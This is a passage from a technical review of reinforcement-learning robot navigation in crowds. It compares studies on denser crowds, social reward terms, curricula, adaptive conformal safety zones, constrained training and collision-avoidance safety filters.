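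The comparison with DS-RNN and SARL is weak evidence about generalisation. Both failed in more than half of episodes with 11 people, the smallest crowd they had trained in, so unfamiliar density can't explain those failures. ORCA and the recurrent network are better comparisons, and the advantage over them is about 12 points rather than the 60 or more that Zhang and colleagues highlight.

The test also covers a narrow range of crowd sizes, since 21 people is only 31% more than the training maximum. The policy's failure rate rose from 6.4% with 19 people to 13.6% with 21, so a designer has no reason to assume that performance would continue to decline gradually with 25.

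The arena is so small that the results are hard to apply to a building. Two random points in a 3 m square are about 1.6 m apart on average. If failures built up at the same rate over a longer trip, a robot crossing 10 m of equally dense crowd would arrive without a collision roughly 39% of the time. This estimate is rough because some collisions may come from awkward starting positions. The simulated people must also be small, because 21 discs of the size used in the 12 m room would cover about 10.8 m², more than the arena's 9 m² floor. The experiment is strong evidence that the cap prevents a software failure, but it does not show that a robot can work safely at two people per square metre.

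### Whether to penalise closeness to people

The policy also had a reward for keeping its distance from people. Such rewards draw on proxemics, the anthropologist Edward Hall's theory that people keep different distances for different kinds of contact. Experiments do not support the intuition that penalising closeness reduces collisions.

Zhang and colleagues first define a score for each situation, called a potential:

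$$\Phi = -w\,d_{goal} - \eta\,C$$

Here d is the distance to the goal, w is its weight, and C is a closeness penalty that adds up over everyone nearby and rises steeply at very short distances. The factor η shrinks as more people surround the robot, so that a larger crowd doesn't by itself increase the total penalty. At each step the robot receives gΦ′ − Φ, where Φ′ is the potential after the step and g is the discount factor, so it is rewarded for changes in closeness rather than for closeness itself.

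With 21 people, the policy succeeded in 79.6% of episodes without the closeness penalty, 80.4% with the penalty but without the scaling factor η, and 86.4% with both. Within the training range, the three versions did not differ consistently. The penalty therefore helped in crowds denser than in training only when it was scaled. With five seeds and standard deviations of up to 7 points, the gain at 21 people is only about two standard errors, but a similar gain at 19 people makes chance a less likely explanation.

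Wang and colleagues, who trained their policy on replayed pedestrians from videos, got the opposite result with a simpler penalty. The robot lost 0.1 points for each step it spent within 0.45 m of a person, and less at greater distances, down to zero at 1.2 m. With this penalty, success fell from 91.4% to 85.0%, and collisions with pedestrians rose from 4.4% to 11.5%. Oddly, the robot also spent more time within 1.2 m of people, 0.42 seconds per episode instead of 0.19.

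A third experiment helps narrow down the reasons. In *Towards Socially Compliant Navigation in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Proxemics-Based Reward Modeling*, Soualhi, Saraydaryan and Matignon (2026) trained two networks, CrowdNav++ and MultiSoc, with four versions of the reward. One had no social term, one penalised short distances to people, and one penalised moving quickly towards them. The fourth penalised increases in a closeness cost and rewarded decreases, much as Zhang and colleagues did, with the cost capped in crowded places. They tested each version among 15 people in a circle crossing and a corridor, with three training runs per version. The table gives success rates, with collision rates in brackets.

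| Social term | CrowdNav++, circle | MultiSoc, circle | CrowdNav++, corridor | MultiSoc, corridor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% (13%) | 88% (11%) | 72% (27%) | 60% (38%) |
| Distance | 81% (16%) | 81% (16%) | 67% (31%) | 66% (33%) |
| Approach speed | 86% (13%) | 85% (13%) | 59% (37%) | 77% (19%) |
| Change in closeness | 87% (12%) | 89% (10%) | 74% (23%) | 80% (20%) |

The change-based term did at least slightly better than no term in all four cases, while the distance penalty did worse than no term in three. Most of the differences could be due to chance, but MultiSoc's 20-point gain in the corridor is too large for that. The robots also kept farther from people, but their paths were 0.8 to 1.6 m longer.

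The form of the penalty might matter. Suppose the robot passes someone, and its closeness score goes from 0 to 1, stays there for three steps and returns to 0. A penalty on closeness subtracts 3 points in total. A penalty on the change in closeness subtracts 1 point as the robot approaches and gives back almost all of it as the robot leaves. The robot still gets an immediate signal that it is moving towards someone, but a brief close pass reduces its total reward only slightly, so this penalty is less likely to discourage it from passing through a crowd at all.

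Soualhi and colleagues' comparison supports this explanation but does not prove it, because their distance penalty also differed from the change-based one in other ways. They also showed that giving the term too much weight lowered success, as the robot began to avoid gaps it could have used. Zhang and colleagues tested the scaling factor directly. *SINRL* (2025) pursues the same goal by averaging the social reward over the people nearby instead of adding it up.

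None of this fully accounts for Wang and colleagues' result. Their videos averaged only 2.5 pedestrians per frame, so a penalty that grows with density is unlikely to be the cause. The penalty doesn't look too heavy either, since 0.42 seconds of closeness is about four steps and subtracts around 0.4 points at most, compared with 5 for a collision. Timeouts fell from 2.7% to 1.4%, so the robot didn't freeze. A policy that comes closer to people when closeness is penalised has probably learned badly. Wang and colleagues report a single run of 30 million steps with this penalty, so more training or another seed might have changed the outcome. Swerving away from one replayed pedestrian may also have put the robot in the way of another who could not react. They tested neither explanation. The most informative next experiment would be to train in the same scenes with a change-based term, over several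 seeds.

For now, a designer who wants a social term in the reward should choose one based on changes in closeness, limit how much it can grow with the crowd, and check that it lowers collisions, since a term called "social" may not.

### Varied training and curricula

Another way to prepare a robot for dense crowds is to vary the crowds it trains in. A curriculum starts with easy crowds and moves on to harder ones.

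Researchers first used curricula to make learning possible. Li, Lu and Meng (2021), in *Human-Aware Robot Navigation via Reinforcement Learning with Hindsight Experience Replay*, trained a robot among five people without examples or a reward for progress. It learned to avoid people but never reached its goal. A second robot practised with one person before moving on to five. When it ran out of time, it also learned from the attempt by treating the place where it had ended up as the goal. It succeeded in 97% of episodes. The result shows that a curriculum can help a robot learn, but Li and colleagues tested the robot only in the crowd it had trained in, so we can't tell from this study whether a curriculum helps in new crowds.

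Sigal and colleagues took up that second question in 2023, after finding that many published methods had never been tested outside their training environment. They trained SARL, CADRL and a recurrent policy in four ways:

- **Baseline:** five ORCA people in a circle crossing for all 10,000 episodes.
- **Varied people:** the same scene, with people following either ORCA or the social force model.
- **Curriculum:** 5,000 episodes in the circle, then 5,000 among ten people in a 10 m square, where some people stopped and became obstacles.
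- **Both:** the curriculum, with varied people in its second half.

All the training scenes had about 0.1 people per m². The tests used four new scenes, two of them larger and two with about 0.2 people per m².

After baseline training, SARL succeeded in 83% of test episodes and collided in 17%. Training with varied people changed these rates little, to 84% and 15%. The curriculum alone cut collisions to 7%, but the robot timed out in 13% of episodes and its success rate fell to 80%. Only the combination greatly improved both measures, with 95% success and 4% collisions. The other two networks gained little. CADRL's success rate stayed between 73% and 77%, and the recurrent policy's best was 61%, compared with 56% for the baseline.

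This was an early sign that varied training helps only if the network can use it. It is weaker evidence about density, because Sigal and colleagues averaged the results over the large scenes and the dense ones, which leaves the effect of density alone unknown. The test crowds also mixed people simulated with ORCA and social-force models, which the policies with varied training had already been trained on. Each result comes from 200 episodes.

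Zhou and colleagues' results, described at the start of this section, are the clearest evidence that training in a dense crowd helps. The policy trained with 20 people did better than the one trained with five, even in the five-person crowd, and took only 0.8 seconds longer to arrive. Moving a policy from a dense crowd to a sparse one is evidently much safer than the reverse.

Researchers now also use curricula based on density. Park, Racca and colleagues (2026), in *Advantage-Driven Explicit Memory for Social Navigation*, gradually raise the maximum density from 0.05 to 0.2 people per m² and draw each episode's density at random between zero and the current maximum, so the robot keeps practising in quiet rooms after it has moved on to busy ones. But their high-density test also uses 0.2 people per m², so it doesn't test the robot in crowds denser than those in training. *Learning Social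 Robot Navigation By Sensing Human Legs* makes training harder as the robot improves, across seven kinds of scene, and then tests the robot in scenes it has not seen. All three algorithms it compares use the same curriculum, so the comparison doesn't measure the curriculum's own effect.

Zhang and colleagues also randomised the number of people in each training episode, but they did not compare this with training at a fixed number. Varying the number means that slots 12 to 16 are sometimes full and sometimes empty, which gives the normaliser a sensible variance for each of them, but it does not help with slot 17. The TASC study of service robots also showed that a policy trained with varied numbers of people can hit fewer walls but slightly more pedestrians.

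Variety in the scenes may matter as much as the number of people. In the Arena simulator, Wang and colleagues' video-trained policy succeeded in 74.2% of scenarios with 10 to 14 pedestrians, compared with 81.2% overall. HEIGHT's success rate fell much further, from 75.0% overall to 53.2%. The videos seldom showed crowds that large, although a few frames contained up to 18 people. The two policies differ in too many ways to attribute the gap to the videos alone, but the result suggests that a robot can learn to cope with dense crowds even if they appear in only some of its training.

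A designer who expects up to 15 people near the robot should therefore train it with more than 15, starting with fewer if it fails to learn, and include some episodes with few people. There is much less evidence for using a robot in crowds denser than any it trained on. In the best-documented case, Zhang and colleagues' policy, the success rate had already fallen by nearly ten percentage points when the crowd was 31% larger than in training.

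## Making it cautious when its predictions of people are unreliable

Training can't include every kind of crowd, but a robot can check its own predictions while it drives. It predicts where a person will be in a quarter of a second, then measures how far off the prediction was. If its recent predictions of that person have been poor, it should keep a greater distance. Yao and colleagues, whose policy did best in the 12 m room, use recent errors to draw a zone around each predicted position and train the robot to stay out of these zones.

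### Turning recent errors into a distance

The zones build on conformal prediction, a statistical method that puts a margin around the output of any predictor. In the basic version, the designer collects past prediction errors, say 99 of them, and uses the 90th smallest as the radius of a circle around the next prediction. The probability that the person will be inside the circle, called the coverage, is then 90%. The predictor doesn't have to be good, because a poor one only makes the circle larger. But the old and new errors must be exchangeable, which means they were equally likely to arrive in any order. If people start walking faster, the new errors tend to be larger than the old ones, and the 90% coverage no longer holds.

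Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, removed this condition by correcting the margin after every prediction. Their method adjusts which percentile of past errors to use, and after a run of misses it can produce an infinite margin, which would leave a robot nowhere to go. Yao and colleagues avoid this by adjusting the radius itself, a variant that Angelopoulos, Candès and Tibshirani (2023) call quantile tracking in *Conformal PID Control for Time Series Prediction*.

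The robot repeats three steps for each person and each predicted position:

1. Predict the position and draw a circle of radius r around it.
2. When the predicted moment arrives, check where the person is. Inside the circle counts as a hit (err = 0) and outside as a miss (err = 1).
3. Update the radius, using a target miss rate α and a step size γ:

$$r_{new} = r + \gamma\,(\text{err} - \alpha)$$

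Suppose α is 0.1, γ is 0.1 and the radius is 0.30 m. A miss raises the radius by 0.1 × 0.9, to 0.39 m. Each later hit lowers it by 0.01 m, so nine hits offset one miss. The radius therefore stays level only when one prediction in ten misses, which is the target rate. If the person becomes harder to predict, more predictions miss and the radius grows.

The radius grows by the same 9 cm whether a person ends up a centimetre or a metre outside the circle. If a person's prediction errors jump to 0.8 m, the radius in this example takes six misses, or 1.5 seconds, to reach that size. With a step size of 0.2, it would take 0.75 seconds, and with 0.05 it would take 3 seconds, but larger steps also make the radius fluctuate more when nothing has changed.

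Gibbs and Candès (2022), in *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts*, avoid choosing one step size by running several in parallel and favouring those that have recently done best. Yao and colleagues use this version with step sizes of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2, each of which produces its own radius. Comparing the radii for a 90% target requires a score that penalises a radius nine times as heavily for being too small as for being too large by the same amount. Yao and colleagues' printed formula reverses these weights, which would favour radii that are too small, so it is worth checking before reimplementing the method. They measured coverage of 90.2% to 92.3% for predictions one to five steps ahead, and the published results suggest that the error did little harm or is only in the text.

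### Training the robot to stay out of the zones

The policy receives the radii as inputs, along with the predicted positions. The radii also define the zones the robot should avoid. The zone around each person's current position extends 0.25 m beyond the distance at which the robot and the person would touch. The zone around each of the next two predicted positions extends r beyond that distance. For a robot of radius 0.2 m and a person of radius 0.4 m, an r of 0.30 m means that their centres should stay at least 0.90 m apart, and one miss raises this to 0.99 m. At each step, the robot receives a penalty of 2.5 times its deepest intrusion into any zone, in metres.

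Constrained reinforcement learning keeps this cost separate from the reward and holds its average to a limit d:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t R_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t C_t\Big] \le d$$

Yao and colleagues use PPO-Lagrangian, an extension of PPO that puts a price λ on each unit of cost. It trains a second critic to estimate future cost, so every command has a reward advantage and a cost advantage. PPO then adjusts the policy using a combination of the two:

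$$A = \frac{A_R - \lambda A_C}{1+\lambda}$$

Training raises λ when the average cost of an episode is above the limit and lowers it, though never below zero, when the average is below the limit. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes λ as a learned price of breaking the limit. Suppose cutting through someone's zone has a reward advantage of 2 and a cost advantage of 0.5. If λ is 1, the combined advantage is 0.75 and the manoeuvre becomes more probable. If λ is 5, the combined advantage is about −0.08 and the manoeuvre becomes less probable.

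A designer could instead subtract a fixed penalty for intrusions from the reward, but would have to guess how large it should be. With a constraint, the designer chooses how much intrusion to accept, and training finds the penalty. Yao and colleagues limit intrusions rather than collisions because collisions are too rare to guide learning well.

The penalty weight λ can be slow to settle. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a cycle in which λ responds late, so the policy first breaks the limit and then becomes too cautious when λ overshoots. One remedy is to base λ on the current excess over the limit and how fast that excess is growing, as well as on its accumulated total.

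### How much the constraint helps

For comparison, Yao and colleagues trained two simpler versions of their policy, one that receives no information about uncertainty and one that receives the radii as inputs but trains without the constraint. They also trained the full method with a crude predictor that projects everyone forward at their current velocity. The table gives success rates in the training crowd and the three changed crowds, with collision rates in brackets.

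| Version | As in training | Some fast walkers | Social-force people | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty, no constraint | 92.7% (7.3%) | 74.2% (25.8%) | 95.7% (4.3%) | 71.1% (28.9%) |
| Uncertainty as input only | 94.1% (5.9%) | 77.0% (23.0%) | 97.4% (2.6%) | 83.1% (16.9%) |
| Full method | 96.9% (2.9%) | 87.2% (12.8%) | 99.0% (1.0%) | 94.1% (5.7%) |
| Full method, crude predictor | 96.0% (3.7%) | 87.1% (12.8%) | 98.5% (1.4%) | 94.5% (5.4%) |

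With fast walkers, giving the policy the radii lowered collisions by less than 3 percentage points, which could be chance because each version had only three training runs. Adding the constraint lowered them by another 10 points. Giving a policy a measure of uncertainty evidently does not make it cautious unless training also encourages caution. When people walked in groups, the radii and the constraint each lowered collisions by 11 or 12 points, although the effect of the radii is uncertain because results varied widely between training runs.

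The crude predictor did about as well as the learned one, which suggests that the zones can make up for poor predictions.

Collisions still rose from 2.9% to 12.8% with fast walkers, or about one crossing in eight. The plainest version collided 2.5 times as often as the full method in the training crowd, but only twice as often with fast walkers. If the full method's main strength were adapting to unreliable predictions, its advantage should have grown when people became harder to predict. It did grow with groups, where the plainest version collided five times as often.

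General caution may therefore explain much of the improvement. The full method takes 17.5 seconds to cross the training crowd, compared with 13.4 seconds for the version that uses uncertainty only as an input. Yao and colleagues did not train a policy with the constraint and fixed-size zones, which would show how much the adaptive radius contributes. They also did not try replacing the constraint with a fixed penalty for intrusions.

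The cost limit lets a designer trade time against safety. Yao and colleagues trained one policy for each of five limits and tested each policy over 1,250 episodes in the training crowd.

| Cost limit | Success | Collision | Travel time | Time intruding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 96.96% | 2.80% | 18.52 s | 2.73% |
| 0.6 | 96.72% | 3.04% | 16.16 s | 3.59% |
| 0.8 | 94.56% | 5.44% | 13.60 s | 5.61% |
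| 1.0 | 94.32% | 5.68% | 13.53 s | 6.62% |
| 1.2 | 93.76% | 6.24% | 12.97 s | 7.31% |

Raising the limit from 0.4 to 0.6 saves 2.4 seconds per crossing and adds three collisions in 1,250 episodes, a difference well within chance. Raising it from 0.6 to 0.8 saves a similar amount of time but adds 30 collisions, about one for every 107 seconds saved. At 1.2, the policy performs much like the version trained without a constraint. Yao and colleagues recommend the lowest limit at which training still converges. On these figures, 0.6 looks like the better choice, but each row comes from a single training run, and a limit that is adequate in the training crowd may be too loose in a faster crowd.

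### What the coverage guarantee promises

The target of 90% coverage applies to a long-run average. Angelopoulos and colleagues proved that if prediction errors never exceed b, the actual miss rate over T predictions differs from the target by at most

$$\frac{b+\gamma}{\gamma\,T}$$

With errors of up to 1 m and a step size of 0.1, the miss rate over T steps can exceed 10% by at most 11/T. It could be as high as 15.5% over a full 50-second episode of 200 steps, and almost 26% over a typical crossing of 70 steps. A person walking straight at the robot at 1 m/s reaches it about nine steps after coming into sensor range. Over nine steps, the bound is above 100%, so it gives no guarantee.

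Coverage in practice is also worst in the first moments. Yao and colleagues start every new person with a radius of 0.1 m for predictions one step ahead, rising to 0.5 m for five steps ahead. In the example they plot, the predictor had too little history at first, and its errors were larger than these radii. After several steps the radii were large enough to cover the errors. Gibbs and Candès showed in 2021 that the corresponding bound for their method is close to the best possible just after the start, unless the starting value is already good. A builder could probably improve on a fixed starting radius by using the robot's recent errors for other people in the same crowd.

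Even without the problem of new arrivals, a method can meet its target on average and still be unreliable at particular moments. Gibbs and Candès (2022) discuss the criticism that an adaptive method might reach its target by alternating between margins that are too small and too large. Their tests on stock prices and COVID-19 cases showed no sign of this. But people are hardest to predict when they turn or stop, so the margins may fail most often when the robot most needs them. Angelopoulos and colleagues point out that guaranteeing coverage at every moment, without any assumptions about the data, would require infinitely large zones.

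Covering each person 90% of the time is also weaker than covering everyone at once 90% of the time. If five people are near the robot and each stays inside their zone 90% of the time, independently of the others, all five are inside only 59% of the time. *CoCoNav* (Guo, Ni and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a single radius for the whole crowd, based on the square root of the sum of everyone's squared errors. Five people with errors of 0.2 m each then need a radius of 0.45 m, which leaves the robot less free space.

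CoCoNav, which uses a programmed planner rather than a learned policy, also has a guarantee about the robot's actual distance from people. In the long run, the share of steps with too little clearance is at most the target miss rate, plus the share of steps in which the robot failed to track a relevant person, plus the share in which no available manoeuvre passed its safety check. Nothing limits the last two terms in advance. The guarantee is therefore weaker in dense crowds, where the robot's sensors work less well and it has less room to manoeuvre.

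### What the cost limit promises

The limit on intrusions holds only on average. A robot and a person of radius 0.4 m touch when their centres are 0.6 m apart, which is 0.25 m inside the person's zone, so a collision counts for at least 0.625 towards the limit. In principle, a policy could collide in 64% of episodes and still meet a limit of 0.4, provided it never entered anyone's zone otherwise. The collision penalty in the reward discourages this. Yao and colleagues call the result "expected safety" and contrast it with control barrier functions, which enforce a safety condition at every step.

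The average also covers only the training crowds. After training, the radii keep adjusting, but the penalty weight λ is no longer used and the policy's weights are fixed. In a new crowd, the zones may grow, but nothing brings the robot's intrusions back under the limit if they exceed it. Radii outside the range used in training are also unfamiliar inputs to the policy.

Calibration also misses dangers that don't show up as prediction errors. In the visibility experiment, the policies used this same method and collided in almost half of episodes when people stopped reacting to the robot. Their zones adjusted throughout the test, but probably stayed small because a person who walks straight on without reacting is easy to predict.

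Santjoko and colleagues point out that someone who steps aside for the robot also departs from the predicted path. The robot registers an error and enlarges the zone around that person, even though they have just made room for it.

### A second test in harder crowds

Li, Guo and Li (2026), in *Risk-Sensitive Crowd Navigation with Adaptive Ellipsoidal Conformal Prediction*, tested Yao and colleagues' method in three new crowds. In the first, a crossing flow, 11 or 12 people cut across the robot's route from both sides at about 1.8 m/s. In the second, a merging flow, 10 to 14 people join into a narrow stream along the route. In the third, three-quarters of the people speed up during the episode, from 0.8 to 1.8 times their normal speed. The method succeeded in 97.3% of episodes in the training crowd, close to the original result, but in only 70.6%, 77.4% and 69.8% in the new crowds. It still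 did better than CrowdNav++ in all three.

Li and colleagues also measured coverage, which is how often the circular zones contained the person's next position. In the crossing flow, coverage averaged 76.7%, well below the 90% target. It was down to 52.3% ten seconds into the episode, about halfway through a typical crossing, and recovered to 91.4% by 20 seconds, too late for many of the crossings. They also capped the radius at 1 m, which removes the formal guarantee, but they attribute the temporary drop in coverage to large changes in the prediction errors.

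They made two changes to the method. The first replaced circles with ellipses. Prediction errors often lie mainly along one direction, so a circle large enough to cover them also takes up space to the sides that the robot could use. For each person, the robot keeps a running average of ee^T, the products of the error's components, which records the direction in which errors are usually largest. This average sets the shape of the ellipse, and the same hit-or-miss update as before sets its size. In the crossing flow, average coverage rose to 81.4%. Across the tests, the average area of the zones shrank from 0.89 to 0.35 m².

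The second change was needed because a limit on average cost can hide a few bad episodes. Li and colleagues adjusted the penalty weight λ according to the mean cost of the worst 5% of recent training episodes, called the conditional value-at-risk. If 95 out of 100 episodes had zero cost and the other five had a cost of 8 each, the overall average would be only 0.4, but the average of the worst 5% would be 8.

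The table gives collision rates. The middle column uses Li and colleagues' training with circular zones, and the last column adds the ellipses.

| Crowd | Yao and colleagues' method | Limit on the worst 5% | With ellipses as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing flow | 26.8% | 25.5% | 21.4% |
| Merging flow | 19.9% | 15.2% | 13.3% |
| People speeding up | 30.1% | 25.1% | 24.3% |

The ellipses helped most in the crossing flow, where many people move along the same line, while the limit on bad episodes helped more in the other two crowds. In the training crowd, the full method barely changed the collision rate (2.2% instead of 2.7%), and the robot spent more time intruding on people's paths (4.3% instead of 3.1%). Even with both changes, the robot collided in 13% to 24% of episodes in the new crowds. The limit applies to the worst 5% of training episodes, so it prepares the robot only for the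 kinds of trouble it met in the training crowd.

### Switching to a cautious controller

A robot could instead use a fast policy in familiar situations and switch to a more cautious one elsewhere. This requires a detector for unfamiliar situations, which Wu, Wang and colleagues at the University of Tokyo built in *Risk-Sensitive Mobile Robot Navigation in Crowded Environment via Offline Reinforcement Learning*. They trained the policy on 500 recorded episodes of an ORCA robot crossing a circle with four people, without letting it practise. Like the policy that imitated the camera holders, it has no examples of how to recover from its own mistakes.

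A density model first learns how common each combination of situation s and command a was in the recordings. Its score, −log P(s, a), is high for rare combinations. But a situation can look familiar and still lead somewhere unfamiliar, so Wu and colleagues add a Lyapunov density model, which looks ahead:

$$G(s,a) = \max\Big\{-\log P(s,a),\ \min_{a'} G(s',a')\Big\}$$

Here s′ is the next situation, and G is the highest score the robot will meet from now on if it chooses commands that keep that highest score as low as possible. Suppose the present score is 3 but every way forward passes through a situation with a score of 8. Then G is already 8, and with a threshold of 6 the robot switches to the cautious controller before it reaches the unfamiliar situation. The cautious controller is a social force model with strong repulsion from people and a weak pull towards the goal.

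The table gives results from 500 episodes in the same kind of scene as the recordings.

| Robot | Success | Collision | Travel time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned policy alone | 78% | 18% | 13.4 s |
| Learned policy with detector | 92% | 5% | 15.0 s |
| Cautious controller alone | 100% | 0% | 18.4 s |

The detector prevented most of the collisions while adding about a third as much time as constant caution would. But this scene was not new to the robot, so the result is little evidence of whether the detector can recognise unfamiliar crowds. Wu and colleagues also set the threshold half a standard deviation below the average score of the training data, so the detector probably classed many ordinary training situations as risky. Since the cautious controller never collided here, handing it control at random moments might also have reduced collisions, but they did not test this.

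Wu and colleagues' tests with more people are better evidence. They compared the Lyapunov detector with a common alternative, which trains four policies and switches when they disagree. In crowds of eight, twice the number in the recordings, the Lyapunov detector led to far fewer collisions with similar travel times. They suggest that all four policies do badly in a very different crowd, so disagreement between them becomes less useful.

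The detector also depends on how the policy's network represents a scene. With a different network, the policy alone collided in 67% of episodes. A strict threshold cut this to 1%, but the robot then took 18.9 seconds, longer than the cautious controller took alone. With that network, it would have been better to use only the cautious controller. Wu and colleagues describe choosing the threshold as an open problem.

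Switching helps only if the cautious controller is safe in the unfamiliar crowd. The people in Wu and colleagues' simulator reacted to the robot, which made the controller's task easier. In the 12 m room, where people ignored the robot, a social force robot collided with someone in nearly every episode with groups. Its settings differed from Wu and colleagues', but if a detector had correctly recognised groups as unfamiliar and switched to that controller, the robot would have been much less safe. Standing still is not safe either when people walk into the robot. The cautious behaviour therefore needs its own tests in the changed crowds before anyone relies on it.

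A general alarm also doesn't indicate what has changed. The method of Santjoko and colleagues, described earlier, gives some indication because it estimates who is reacting to the robot. It also adjusts the robot's behaviour gradually instead of switching from one behaviour to another, so when the estimate is uncertain, the robot uses a behaviour in between.

This works better when the estimates of who is reacting are more accurate. Santjoko and colleagues replaced their estimator with an older one that compares people's movements with a fixed model of how they weigh their goals against safety. The older estimator was right 72.2% of the time, compared with 84.8% for theirs, even though it was given everyone's goal. In crowds that mixed reactive and non-reactive people, the better estimates lowered the collision rate from 6.6% to 4.9% and shortened the average path from 14.1 to 13.6 m. Perfect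 knowledge of who was reacting would have raised the success rate, averaged over all five crowds, by only one more point, to 97.1%.

Mistaking an oblivious person for a reactive one is the more dangerous error, so Santjoko and colleagues include a setting η that can shift the blend towards caution:

$$\kappa = \frac{\eta\bar\kappa}{\eta\bar\kappa + (1-\eta)(1-\bar\kappa)}$$

Here κ̄ is the weighted average of the estimates and κ is the share of the cooperative correction that the robot applies. At η = 0.5 the two are equal. In the earlier example with two people ahead, κ̄ was about 0.38, and lowering η to 0.25 would reduce κ to 0.17. When nobody is nearby, however, the robot applies the full correction; the rationale is that open space calls for efficiency. So if someone suddenly comes out of a doorway close to the robot, it will be at its least cautious, and the estimator will have no data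 yet on how that person moves.

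## Adding a filter that overrides dangerous commands

The cost limit in Yao and colleagues' method holds only on average, so the policy can still issue a dangerous command at any moment. A safety filter checks each command before it reaches the motors and replaces dangerous commands with safe ones. The check relies on a simple model of how the robot brakes and how people can move. If that model is right, the protection also holds in crowds that the policy never trained in.

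### The space a robot needs to stop

Suppose a robot drives at 1 m/s, takes 0.2 seconds to react and then brakes at 1 m/s². It travels 0.2 m before the brakes act and 0.5 m while braking, so it stops after 1.2 seconds and 0.7 m. A person walking towards it at 1.5 m/s covers 1.8 m in that time. To be at rest before contact, the robot needs 2.5 m of clear space when it starts to react. For a robot speed v, reaction delay t, braking rate a and walking speed w, the clearance is

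$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a} + w\left(t + \frac{v}{a}\right)$$

Most of this distance comes from the person's movement. If the person walks at 2 m/s, the robot needs 3.1 m.

A strict filter has to assume that anyone nearby could turn and walk straight at the robot. At one person per square metre, roughly the density of Trautman's dining hall, about 20 people stand within 2.5 m of the robot, so the filter would never allow 1 m/s. Even at 0.1 m/s, the robot needs 0.48 m of clearance, or about 1.1 m between centres for a robot of radius 0.2 m and people of radius 0.4 m. On average, three or four people stand closer than that, so the robot freezes.

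Even in the much emptier 12 m room, the filter would slow the robot most of the time. Nobody there walks faster than 1 m/s, so the robot needs 1.9 m of clearance to drive at full speed, or 2.5 m between centres. On average, 2.7 people are within that distance of the robot. If they were scattered at random, that space would be empty only about 7% of the time.

A filter that lets a robot cross a crowd at a useful speed must therefore assume more about people than their top speed, for example that they will keep walking in roughly the same direction. That assumption is less certain to hold in a new crowd.

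### Why the promise is to be at rest

No filter can guarantee that contact will never happen, because a person who walks faster than the robot can always catch it. *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) instead proves what it calls passive safety, which means that if a collision happens, something ran into the robot while it was standing still. The proof covers a broad class of steering algorithms and allows for reaction delays, bounded sensor errors and obstacles that move in any way up to a known top speed.

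A passively safe robot may still stop right in front of someone who has no time to avoid it. Mitsch and colleagues also define passive friendly safety, under which the robot leaves others enough room to stop. This requires assumptions about how quickly people react and slow down. If a person walking at 1.5 m/s takes half a second to react and then slows at 2 m/s², they cover 1.3 m before stopping, which raises the clearance in the example from 2.5 to 3.8 m. Someone looking at a phone may not react at all, so passive friendly safety, unlike passive safety, depends on people paying attention.

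### Barrier functions and the nearest safe command

A control barrier function, h, is a number that is zero or more when the robot is safe and negative when it is not. The gap between the robot and a person is a simple example. The filter limits how fast h may fall:

$$\dot h \ge -\alpha h$$

With α equal to 1 per second, the gap may close at 1 m/s when it is 1 m wide, at 0.5 m/s when it is 0.5 m wide, and not at all when it reaches zero. If the policy's command breaks this condition, the filter solves a small optimisation to find the closest command that meets it. For a robot whose command is its velocity v, near a stationary obstacle, the optimisation is

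$$v_{safe} = \arg\min_v \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert v - v_{policy}\rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \nabla h \cdot v \ge -\alpha h$$

Here ∇h is the direction in which h grows fastest, which is straight away from the obstacle. *CBF-RL* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025) uses the exact solution that exists for a single condition of this kind, which takes almost no computation. The filter adds just enough velocity away from the obstacle to meet the condition. Suppose the gap to a standing person is 0.5 m and the policy commands 0.8 m/s towards them and 0.6 m/s sideways. The filter cuts the speed towards the person to 0.5 m/s and leaves the sideways speed unchanged.

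If the person is walking, their motion also changes h. In the same example, a person approaching at 1 m/s already exceeds the permitted closing speed of 0.5 m/s, so the filter makes the robot back away at 0.5 m/s. If they approach at 2 m/s, the robot would have to back away at 1.5 m/s. A robot with a top speed of 1 m/s can't do this, so no available command meets the condition.

Kim (2026) argues in *Is Your Safe Controller Actually Safe?* that many published guarantees overlook this problem. Kim distinguishes a candidate barrier, which only describes safe positions, from a valid one, for which the robot always has a physically possible command that meets the condition. The gap alone is not a valid barrier for a robot with momentum. At 1 m/s and 10 cm from a wall, the gap is positive but the robot can no longer stop in time. A valid barrier must exclude every state in which the gap is less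 than the braking distance, v²/(2a).

The value of α matters for the same reason. A robot that closes a gap as fast as the condition allows must decelerate at a rate of α times its speed. At 1 m/s, an α of 1 requires braking at 1 m/s², which the robot in the example can just manage. An α of 2 requires 2 m/s², so the filter would let the robot come too close before braking.

Many demonstrations avoid the difficulty by modelling a robot that reaches any velocity instantly. Kim points out that such a robot can always stay safe among stationary obstacles by stopping, so these demonstrations give little evidence that a filter would keep a heavier robot safe. CrowdNav makes the same simplification, so a filter tested there never has to account for braking.

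The nearest safe command can also leave the robot stuck. If a person stands directly between the robot and its goal, the policy commands straight ahead, and the filter removes the forward motion without adding any sideways motion. *BIG-CBF* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with six programmed behaviours, including passing on either side and yielding. The robot briefly simulates each one, picks the best and sends the resulting command through the filter. The safety margin covers delay, errors in predicting people, the robot's motion between updates and its failure to follow commands exactly. In simulation, the robot succeeded in 99.78% of episodes across nine scenarios. A physical robot completed 15 runs without contact, but with so few runs, the true contact rate could still be as high as 18%.

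### Finding the situations with no way out

Reachability analysis finds the situations in which the robot can no longer be sure of avoiding a collision. It starts with all collisions and works backwards in time, marking a situation as unsafe if people moving within their assumed limits could cause a collision whatever the robot does. The result is a value function, which is positive where the robot still has a safe way to continue and negative where it may not.

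The value accounts for braking. A robot 0.4 m from a wall at 1 m/s, braking at 1 m/s², would overshoot by 0.1 m, so its value is −0.1. But the calculation takes a lot of computing. With 100 grid points per variable, a model with three variables has a million situations to evaluate, and one with five has 10 billion. A robot entering an unfamiliar room can't repeat the calculation every time its sensors detect another wall.

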